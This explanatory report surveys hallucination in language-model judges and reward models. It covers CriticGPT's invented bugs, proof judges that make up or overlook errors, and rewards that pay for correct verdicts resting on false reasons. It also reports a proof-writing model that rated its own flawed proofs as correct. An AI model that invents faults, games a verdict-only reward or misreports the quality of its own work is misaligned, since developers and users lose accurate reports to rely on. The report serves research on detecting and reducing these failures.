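# Hallucination in language-model judges and reward models, and attempts to ground them

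## What a language-model judge is and what it means for one to hallucinate

A language-model judge is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) that grades or compares the outputs of a model, often another language model. The practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", caught on because the older ways of grading open-ended text were either expensive or crude. Human experts read closely, but they cost a lot and do not always agree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, so they do poorly on stories, instructions and the like. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the judge as a way to get roughly an expert's attention to context at roughly the price of an automatic metric.

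They put the definition in one line:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the thing to grade, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps an earlier conversation), and ⊕ joins the two into a single prompt. P_LLM is the probability distribution from which the model draws its text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The evaluation, E, is generated like any other text from the model, and nothing in the formula makes it true of x. Gu and colleagues also define a *reliable* judge, which adds validation steps around the model. Most remedies for hallucination propose what those steps should be.

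An evaluation usually has two parts. The *verdict* is the score, label or preference that the judge returns, such as a mark from 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two answers (sometimes with ties allowed) or, less often, a pick from a longer list. The *rationale*, or critique, is the written justification for the verdict. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) write a judgment as a pair, J = (r, v), with the rationale r before the verdict v. The notation is useful because a verdict can be right even when its rationale is nonsense.

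### Reward models, rubrics and reference answers

Much of the worry about judges comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored high. The model being trained is called the *policy*. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers use a *reward model* to score them.

A *scalar reward model* returns only a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) argues that reducing many different human judgments to one score makes such a model prone to reward accidental features of the preferred answers, like their length or formatting. A *generative reward model* writes reasons before its verdict, and the verdict then serves as the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*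 (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) credits this explicit reasoning with making generative models more accurate and more robust than scalar ones. But every time a generative reward model runs, it makes several statements that can be checked against the answer and found false. A scalar reward model can't fail in this way, however wrong its score, because it makes no statements about the answer.

Judges seldom work from the answer alone. Many also get a *rubric*, a list of criteria with the marks for each. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge of mathematical proofs a rubric with three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. A rubric can also be a checklist. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out legal tasks over many steps, the judge returns a yes or no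 for each item and, for any violation, the passage of the model's work responsible. Some criteria are harder to check this way. The medical rubrics that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews cover empathy and naturalness as well as factuality and safety, and it is hard to say which passage would settle a dispute about naturalness.

A *reference answer* is a correct or exemplary answer that the judge receives for comparison. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) gave a judge the task, the patient's text and the correct answer, and had it mark each response 0 or 1 for hallucination, omission and incompleteness, with a short justification from the evidence. A reference answer is different from the original material on which the graded answer was based. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a judge with only a reference answer did no better than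 one that saw only the output. Balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty outputs and its accuracy on sound ones, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 without it. The whole gain in finding errors came from the original material. In this report, *source* means whatever a judgment ought to rest on, whether a document, a reference answer, a rulebook or the graded answer itself.

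The effect of a false statement in a judge's rationale depends on how the judgment is used. When the judgment serves as a reward, the policy receives only the score, not the reasons. Developers who compare models or pick the best of several answers also use only the verdicts. With a critique, a person or another model acts on the reasons themselves. Shao and colleagues use one judge in both ways. Its scores train a model that writes proofs, and during search they send each promising proof back for revision with one of the judge's analyses, preferably one that reports a problem. If the reported problem does not exist, the model is still instructed to fix it.

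### The five kinds of hallucinated judgment

A *hallucinated judgment* is one that contains a claim unsupported by the graded answer, the source or established fact. The term does not imply intent. The healthcare review calls a similar notion "evaluation hallucination" and mentions judges that misdescribe answers, fabricate flaws or alter the task. For example, one prototype built on OpenAI's GPT-4o changed matching problems instead of solving them as given. The instructions that Sun and colleagues wrote for a model that audits a judge's claims one at a time can serve as a working test. A claim fails the audit if it is false, misrepresents the answer, attributes one answer's content to the other, or refers to content that does not exist.

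For example, the source might be a shop's refund page, which allows refunds for 30 days but none on opened software. A customer who bought a game ten days ago and has opened it asks whether he can return it. The model correctly answers no, because the shop gives no refund on opened software. But the judge fails the answer for "stating a 14-day limit", though no such limit appears in the answer or on the refund page.

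That judgment is an invented fault. With the same page, question and answer, the other kinds would look like this:

| Kind | What the judge writes | What is wrong with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fault | Fail: the answer states a 14-day limit. | The answer gives no time limit at all. | Wrong |
| Invented merit | Pass, with a bonus mark: the answer also explains the 30-day window. | The answer never mentions the window. | The pass is right, the bonus is not |
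| Invented quotation | Fail: the refund page reads "opened games may be exchanged for cash". | No such sentence is on the page. | Wrong |
| Invented outside fact | Fail: the law of every country obliges shops to refund opened games. | There is no such universal law. | Wrong |
| Right verdict on an unsupported reason | Pass: after ten days the refund period is over. | The period is 30 days, so it is still running. | Right |

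The kinds overlap slightly. Faults, merits, quotations and outside facts are categories of what the judge made up, while "right verdict on an unsupported reason" describes the role of the made-up claim in the argument, and that claim can be of any kind. The invented merit in the table also accompanies a correct pass, but the pass could be justified without it, whereas the last judgment has no argument without the claim about the expired refund period.

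They also have to be detected in different ways. Comparing the judge's passes and fails with a human's would reveal the three wrong verdicts but miss the other two cases. A text search would expose the invented quotation. Detecting the invented fault or the invented merit requires reading the answer, and the prompt that *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses to check proof-graders includes this test of whether the text of the proof supports the claimed error. Neither the answer nor the refund page would help detect the invented law.

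Real judges make the same errors, though in less clear-cut ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues give an example in which a judge and a human reviewer compared two short essays on the causes of the French Revolution. Both preferred the same essay, but the judge declared both essays factually correct and chose the better one for its structure, while the reviewer chose it because the other contained historical inaccuracies.

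Sun and colleagues give the clearest example of a judge reaching the right verdict for a false reason. The question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer correctly gave 6.62 hours. The other gave about five minutes, the result of dividing by 3,600 instead of multiplying. Qwen3-8B judged the pair twice and preferred the correct answer both times. In one judgment, it identified the conversion error. In the other, it called the five-minute conclusion "factually correct" and preferred the 6.62-hour answer because it used the customary rounded value for the speed of light. Outcome-only training, which rewards the right verdict whatever the reasons, gives both judgments the same reward.

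### Bias, taste and reasons that miss the point

Judges have faults other than hallucination, and fixing one may not fix another. A *bias* is a systematic preference for something that should not affect the judgment. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) lists the familiar biases towards answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers from the judge's own family of models. A judge that preferred a three-paragraph refusal to the one-sentence refusal in the refund example because it was longer would be biased without having asserted anything false. A hallucination occurs in a single judgment, while it generally takes many judgments to establish a bias.

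Still, bias may be one cause of invented reasons. Tapwal and colleagues showed judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extractive system, and varied only the labels, which were absent, true, swapped, or replaced by an impressive badge that carried no information. Since the texts stayed the same, any change in the explanation had to come from the label or from chance. The explanations changed substantially with the labels. An explanation that follows a label may contain no falsehood, but because it isn't based on the evidence, it is true only by luck.

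A judge can also give a reason that is true but irrelevant. In the example that Lai and colleagues use, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge picks the kinder of two replies because it does, in fact, have a bulleted list. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with advertisements that had to stay under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini praised one set for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting the characters, whereas the larger o3 noticed that the other set broke the limit. Both models chose the same winner. Lai and colleagues measure "spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts whose rationale does not match a reference judgment. This is not a hallucination rate, because the measure includes shallow reasons as well as invented ones.

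Differences of taste are also separate from hallucination. Another judge in the Wang, Wang and colleagues paper criticised "I'm so sorry to hear" as possibly too sombre for a message to a friend who had lost his job. A reader may disagree, but there is no document to check the criticism against. Likewise, a judge that marked down the refund answer for its curt tone would not have misquoted or invented anything.

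Finally, hallucination by the judge is different from hallucination by the model it grades, which is what most people mean by the word. If the refund answer had really given a 14-day limit, the answer would have been the hallucination and the judge's complaint would have been accurate. Judges are often used to measure hallucination in other models. In *HalluScan* (2026), for instance, a judge splits an answer into claims and decides whether each has support, and the answer's hallucination score is the share of claims without support. But the judge can hallucinate too, and the score doesn't show whether the judge or the graded model was at fault.

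### "Supported by the source" and "true"

A claim can be supported by its source and still be false, or be true without that support. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) call agreement with the supporting documents *faithfulness* and factual accuracy *correctness*, and they had annotators label the two separately. In their example, a question asks when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document gives 1949 as the year of publication, the answer gives 1949 as the year of writing, and by their account Orwell wrote the book in 1948. A hasty judge would call the answer faithful, but a strict one would object that the document gives only the year of publication.

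Which standard applies depends on the judge's task. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote guidelines word for word, instructed the judge to treat the quotation as the only evidence and to use no outside knowledge. Under that rule, a medically true sentence fails if its quotation does not support it. This is the right result because the quotation is meant to let a reader verify the claim.

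The rule's weakness is that sources have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a cited document is no longer in force. The judges had a publisher's record of replacements. When the researchers deleted entries from it, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts, usually without comment. In the refund example, suppose the shop began to accept opened games yesterday but has not updated its page. The answer is then supported by the page but false. A judge that passes it makes an error, but the error comes from the page, so it does not count as a hallucinated judgment under the definition above.

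People who build and study judges disagree about how to deal with hallucination. Some would train the judge on its reasons, so that a correct verdict with an invented reason gets a lower reward than a correct verdict with a sound one. Others would give the judge the source and have a separate checker test the judge's claims against it. A stricter proposal is to limit what the judge can write, either by allowing only a yes or no for each rubric item or by using constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to any token that breaks a set rule. Some would ignore the rationale and measure only how often the verdicts are right, since the policy receives only the verdict in training.

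## Why judges invent content, and how often

The choice between these remedies depends partly on why judges invent content. Providing a source should help a judge that lacks evidence, but a judge that fails to use the evidence it has may need different training. Researchers have tested some possible causes directly, while others are inferred from how developers train and prompt judges.

One cause has nothing to do with judging. A judge is a language model, and language models state falsehoods in other kinds of work too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Any model can then double as a classifier, which counts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.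 They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid texts and random errors. The last two terms are small when errors far outnumber valid texts and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, a stranger's name gives no clue to their birthday, so the classifier does badly at telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and the model must produce false dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors.

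A judge that has to recall an obscure statute is in much the same position, but one that misreports the answer in its own prompt already has the facts in front of it. Kalai and colleagues also give an example of this second kind of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. They attribute V3's error to the model's poor fit to the task rather than to a missing fact.

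### Rewards for the verdict alone

Outcome-only training is the usual way to train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, write out its reward. Given a prompt x and two answers, y_a and y_b, the judge produces a trajectory τ = (c, l̂), in which c is its reasoning and l̂ is the answer it prefers. If l is the answer that the training data mark as better, then

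R(τ) = 1 if l̂ = l, and 0 otherwise.

The reasoning c does not appear on the right-hand side, so this training does not supervise it. When a judgment earns the reward, training makes the whole text more likely, including any invented sentences. A judge that guesses between the two possible answers earns the reward half the time.

It is harder to establish whether judges invent more as a result. Sound reasons should lead to the right verdict more often than invented ones do, so rewarding correct verdicts should also favor sound reasons somewhat. The reward does improve the verdicts themselves. When Sun, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with only the reward for verdicts, its accuracy on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers rose from 56.7% to 62.5%.

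*AdvancedMathBench* comes closer to testing the judge's reasons. The researchers trained another open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, to judge mathematical proofs. In one version, the reward depended only on the verdict. In the other, a second model also compared the judge's analysis with an expert's notes on the proof. Before training, the judge rejected 51.6% of flawed proofs. Verdict-only training raised this to 67.3%, while training that also rewarded the reasons raised it to 72.1%. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the two versions differ by four or five proofs at most.

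The results on valid proofs offer less hope that better-supervised reasons will stop a judge from inventing faults. Before training, the judge wrongly rejected 23.9% of valid proofs. After training, it wrongly rejected 34.5% with the verdict-only reward and 33.9% with the reward for reasons, which is practically the same. The claim that outcome-only training *causes* invention is still an inference, though a reasonable one, and it motivates the work on DeepSeekMath-V2.

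### Knowledge that the judge lacks or does not use

Sun, Yu and colleagues also measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on its knowledge. They had several models solve problems and, separately, choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problems. Models that solved more problems also judged better. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, every model's accuracy as a judge rose to around 95%. So missing knowledge causes wrong verdicts, and supplying it removes most of them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found the same for missing evidence when judges were given the original material.

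More surprisingly, the models often misjudged problems that they could solve. The "solve-to-judge gap" is the chance that a model, acting as judge, picks the wrong answer to a problem it has solved. It ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across the models, whereas random guessing would give 50%.

In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the problem is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem correctly when asked to, it made errors when judging an answer of 10 against an answer of 4, which rested on the false point (2, 2). It invented a merit in the wrong answer, writing that it had "properly deduced" its point, and a fault in the right answer, writing that its point did not follow from the given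 steps.

Sun, Yu and colleagues think that models get worse at solving problems when the task is to judge. Their remedy makes the judge write its own solution first. It earns 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict. (Where no answer is objectively correct, as in creative writing, a scalar reward model scores the solution instead.) The effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gap, averaged over three sets of questions, was as follows:

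| Training reward | Wrong verdicts on problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.3% |
| Correct solution only | 44.5% |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4% |
| Both | 21.1% |

Rewarding the judge only for its solutions made it worse than not training it. The judge apparently has to learn to use its solution in the verdict, which is good evidence that failing to use knowledge is a separate problem from lacking it. However, the gap counts wrong verdicts, which can occur without invented claims. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem on one attempt can fail on the next.

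*AdvancedMathBench* compared how well eleven models wrote proofs with how well they judged them, using 31 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. Better provers were better at rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.784), but they tended to be worse at accepting valid ones (−0.492, which is weak evidence with only eleven models). GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting was the best prover but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs, while the worst prover, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 96%. A judge that cannot follow a proof seems more likely to accept it than to make up an error in it. It may well still invent merits, since a rationale that describes a broken step as sound makes a false claim about the proof.

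### No room for "cannot tell"

Kalai and colleagues also argue that grading can reward guessing. Some tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so a model should guess however small p is. They prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew the date.

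They propose to announce a penalty for errors in the question itself. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so a guess is worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is three points. A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from guessing and does better to abstain.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests this on 4,326 short factual questions with four models. As a precaution, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the precaution cut errors but lowered every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated scoring rules equivalent to a one-point penalty, the precaution raised scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. But the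 stated rules alone did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of three and nine points and no precaution, all four scored below the zero they would have got by answering nothing.

These experiments concern models that answer questions, so extending them to judges is an inference. In the outcome-only reward above, l̂ has to be one answer or the other. A judge that cannot tell which is better cannot say so in its verdict, and a guess earns 0.5 on average. Even where the rules allow a tie, a tie means that the answers are equally good, not that the judge doesn't know which is better. The argument about guessing therefore carries over almost unchanged, but the step from a guessed verdict to invented reasons is weaker. A judge could in principle guess and write that it saw little difference between the answers, and the reward neither favours this over a confident story nor rules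 it out.

Judges can also pass the incentive to bluff on to the models they grade. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model graders sometimes mark wrong bluffs as correct, and that on the ten-point rubric of the WildBench benchmark, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models favor confident answers because the people who supplied the preferences did.

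### Instructions to find fault

Many judging prompts ask for errors. *AdvancedMathBench* tells its judge that the proof may contain errors, asks for a list of "logical errors, incorrect steps, or unjustified leaps", and recommends a conservative judgment where a plausible step lacks justification. These instructions could plausibly lead a model to report errors in a correct proof, although the prompt also allows an empty list and forbids penalties for unusual methods. This effect is an inference, because *AdvancedMathBench* used only one prompt. Testing it would require giving the same judge the same proofs with a neutral prompt.

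The evidence is better for a related cause, which is training a judge mostly on faulty examples. For *AdvancedMathBench*, experts annotated the hardest proofs the researchers could find, and most turned out to be wrong. Adding these proofs to the training data made the judge better at rejecting flawed proofs, but also raised its rejection rate for valid ones from 33.9% to 43.2%. The researchers then used the experts' corrections to repair faulty proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired versions as valid examples, which lowered that rate to 18.6%. On this small test, changing the mix of examples reduced false rejections far more than rewarding good reasons had.

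### CriticGPT, 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) already showed a clear tension between finding real faults and inventing false ones. For this study, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quoted parts of the answer and commented on each. It was meant to help the people who rate answers for training, because they miss many faults.

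The researchers tested it on inserted and naturally occurring bugs. They paid contractors to insert subtle errors into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The naturally occurring bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, while the natural ones were closer to the mistakes models make.

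Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on, among other things, whether it pointed out the known bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick or contained a "fake problem". For the last question, 1 meant no, 7 meant yes and 4 meant "I'm unsure", an option the judges in the previous examples did not have. This rating measures whether a critique contains at least one invented bug, not how many it contains.

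The researchers trained the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward model that predicted the contractors' overall ratings. Most of the code samples it trained on had an inserted bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs were much worse, and the researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed too little about critiques when they had no known bug to check against.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each review. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's 63% of the time. But both models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than the humans did. Training brought CriticGPT's rate below ChatGPT's but not near the human level, and McAleese and colleagues still called it "quite high" in absolute terms.

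They also found that critics that invented more bugs were more likely to catch the real ones, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the actual bug and a false one. They compared this to the trade-off between precision (the share of a critic's claims that are true) and recall (the share of real bugs it finds). They did not know which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a model again for each setting.

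The contractors' ratings probably miss some invented problems. In one published example, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and objected to the name the program gave an imported library and to its handling of an authentication tag. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but a reader would need to know the library to tell which. The contractors said they sometimes lacked that sort of knowledge. They also agreed less on questions such as whether a critique contained nitpicks than on whether it had found the known bug.

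In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique marked down only 6% of flawless answers to a similar degree, so the critic was evidently finding real errors. About three-quarters of its complaints were not judged serious, but some of those will have been correct complaints about minor problems, so this share is not an invention rate either.

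### Trading bugs for inventions with Force Sampling Beam Search

To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues developed a search procedure that they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works as follows:

1. Append the marker that opens a quotation to the critique, which forces the model to pick out some part of the answer and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
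3. Remove the token that ends each of the two critiques, along with any final paragraph that has no quotation. Append the marker again, so that the model has to make a further complaint, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the selection and sampling until there have been four rounds in all. The first round gives 4 critiques and the other three give 8 each, which makes 28.
5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest value of the reward model's score plus a bonus for each highlighted passage.

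A larger bonus per highlight favors critiques with more highlights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one critique has two highlights and a score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. The first ranks higher with a bonus of 0.1 per highlight (1.2 to 0.9), but the second ranks higher if the bonus is 0.3 (1.9 to 1.6). The researchers tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT's critiques two to five highlights on average, and used the one that averaged four highlights for most of their results.

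Step 3 demands more faults by making the model start another complaint even when it was ready to stop. Choosing among all 28 critiques limits the damage, because a short critique from the first round can still win. The choice is only as good as the reward model, though, which predicts what contractors would think of a critique. No step runs the code or tests whether a reported bug exists. Within those limits, the procedure let developers choose a more thorough or a more cautious critic without retraining it. The results also depended on which model wrote the critiques, since the same search made ordinary ChatGPT more thorough but never very precise.

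When contractors started from a CriticGPT critique and edited it, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. They had more than critiques contractors wrote unaided, but were also considerably more thorough. For a given level of thoroughness, contractors editing its critiques made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone at any setting. On difficult competition problems, however, an early critic did not significantly help people tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

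### False errors in proof-checking, 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* has more recent figures. Its test for judges contains 888 model-written proofs, which mathematicians with doctoral-level training checked from beginning to end. A proof counts as valid only if the experts found no errors, not even small, fixable ones. A judge counts as rejecting a proof if it lists at least one substantive error, so the share of valid proofs it rejects is the share in which it reported an error that the experts did not find.

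| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 8.5% | 44.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 19.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 21.6% | 26.2% |
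| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |

The trade-off from 2024 is still there. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never faulted a valid proof but missed most of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 caught nearly three-quarters of the flawed proofs but faulted about one valid proof in five. The trade-off doesn't always hold, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.5 on both counts. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, keeping proofs on which a model's repeated checks had disagreed, so the rates on everyday work could be quite different.

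A false error in this sense is not always invented. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections at the highest effort setting, they attributed 94 to excessive strictness, meaning that the model had treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real mistake. A judge that objects to a routine step the proof did skip has described the proof correctly and is wrong only about the gap's importance. Intern-S2-Preview-35B made 17 false rejections. Twelve were over-strict, and the other five came from a mismatch of interpretation, as when a judge expects one standard definition and rejects a proof for using an equivalent one. These five are closer to hallucination, because calling such a proof wrong is a false statement about mathematics.

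The false errors also do not look random. The finished version of the researchers' own judge checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. A single check wrongly rejected 18.6% of valid proofs. If the eight checks had erred independently, about 81% of valid proofs would have failed at least one, but only 20.6% did. The judge evidently kept rejecting the same few proofs, so repeating the check would do little to expose the false errors.

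The benchmark also grades the judge's reasons for rejecting a flawed proof. Another model compares them with the expert's notes and gives 1 point if the judge found all the relevant errors and added no significant false ones, 0.75 if it found the main error but missed others or added a few false ones, and 0.5 if the reasons matched poorly. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting averaged about 0.75 per flawed proof it rejected, while Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected far fewer, averaged about 0.92. But the grade does not distinguish between overlooking an error and inventing one. Neither this grade nor the contractors' ratings of CriticGPT counts invented claims. Counting them would require splitting each critique into separate claims and checking every one against the proof or the code.

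## The case for training judges on their reasons

Training a judge only on outcomes rewards an invented rationale as much as a sound one, so an obvious remedy is to reward the rationale too. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeekMath-V2, and the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models have both argued for this. The DeepSeek team points out that a judge can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that do not exist. The Qwen team argues that a judge rewarded only for its verdicts tends to learn shortcuts that lead to the right choice without real reasoning.

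Wang, Wang and colleagues, also at Alibaba, argue that judges can choose correctly for bad reasons because there are so few possible verdicts. They tested this by comparing judging with mathematics. Models that solved a mathematics problem had almost always reasoned validly, because bad reasoning can lead to many wrong answers and seldom to the right one. When models chose correctly between two answers, their critiques were flawed much more often, in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open judge. Developers who train models on mathematics often drop or rewrite multiple-choice questions to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, but a choice between two answers can't be rewritten that way.

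In these figures, "flawed" means that the critique shared too few of its main arguments with a human reviewer's. A critique can fail that test without containing a false statement, and most of the work on rewarding reasons has the same problem. Qwen's method, for example, checks whether a judge's reasons match those of human experts, whereas DeepSeek's tests directly for hallucination by checking whether the faults a judge reports exist in the proof.

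### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025, Shao and colleagues described two rewards for their judge of mathematical proofs. The original one covered only the score and the format:

R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the score a mathematician gave the proof and s′ is the judge's score. Each is 0, 0.5 or 1. R_format is 1 if the response contains specific phrases and has a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise.

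On a flawless proof, this reward already penalizes made-up errors. A judge that makes up a minor error and lowers the score to 0.5 earns 0.5 instead of 1. But on a flawed proof, a judge that gives the correct lower score gets the full reward whether the fault it reports is real or made up. Suppose a proof leaves out one case and the mathematician gave it 0.5. A judge that reports the missing case and gives 0.5 earns 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A judge that overlooks the missing case, reports a division by zero that occurs nowhere in the proof, and gives 0.5 also earns 1.

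To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues introduced *meta-verification*, in which a second model grades the judge's analysis. Mathematicians first graded a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. Its instructions call for 0 if all the reported faults are unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. If every fault holds up, or the analysis reports none, the grade is 1, unless the analysis is inaccurately worded or its score does not follow from its faults, which makes it 0.5. The grade then multiplies the old reward:

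R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

For the proof with the missing case, a meta-verifier that follows its instructions would change the rewards like this:

| What the judge reports | Judge's score | Old reward | R_meta | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only an invented division by zero | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The missing case and the invented division | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
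| No fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The judge that reports only an invented fault now gets no reward instead of full reward, so it would do better to report no fault. Adding an invented fault to a real one halves the reward.

The last row also shows that an analysis that finds no fault counts as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors, so a judge is penalized for missing an error only through its score. The meta-verifier is also instructed to disregard anything positive in the analysis, so praising a broken step carries no penalty in itself. Meta-verification in this form therefore addresses invented faults but not invented merits. That priority is sensible if a model will later try to repair whatever the judge criticizes, although false praise could also steer the model away from the step that needs repair.

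After training with the new reward, the average grade of the judge's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The reasons seem to have improved, but the meta-verifier supplied both these grades and the grades in the reward. A judge that had merely learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly would show the same rise. Mathematicians could check for this by grading analyses from before and after the training, but Shao and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The starting average of 0.85 suggests that the judge trained only on scores was not inventing most of its faults, though the average includes analyses that reported no faults and so had little to get wrong.

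Shao and colleagues used the same idea on the policy, the model that writes the proofs. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, this model tended to call its work correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They therefore made it earn part of its reward for an honest assessment:

R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Y is the judge's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which again multiplies the accuracy of the score by a meta-verification grade. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect earns 0. If the model instead scores that proof 0 and identifies a real fatal error, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1, so the model gains much more by fixing a real error than by admitting it.

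### Qwen's rationale consistency

A reported fault in a proof either exists or does not. It is harder to say what makes a reason correct when the question is which of two advertisements or stories is better. In February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues of the Qwen team proposed to use the reasons of human experts as the standard. Their measure, *rationale consistency*, is the share of the experts' reasons that a judge's own reasons recover. It works as follows:

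1. Take comparisons from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts chose between two answers and explained their choice in prose. GPT-5 splits each explanation into single points and drops repetitions and general remarks. Keep the comparisons that have three to seven points.
2. Have the judge list its five most important reasons before it gives its verdict.
3. Have another model rate how well each of the judge's reasons matches each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason that is too general to locate the problem gets 0.
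4. Pair reasons with points so that the ratings add up to as much as possible, using each reason and each point at most once. This stops one sweeping reason from counting for several points.

If S_k is the total rating for comparison k, H_k is the number of human points and N is the number of comparisons, then

rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ S_k / H_k

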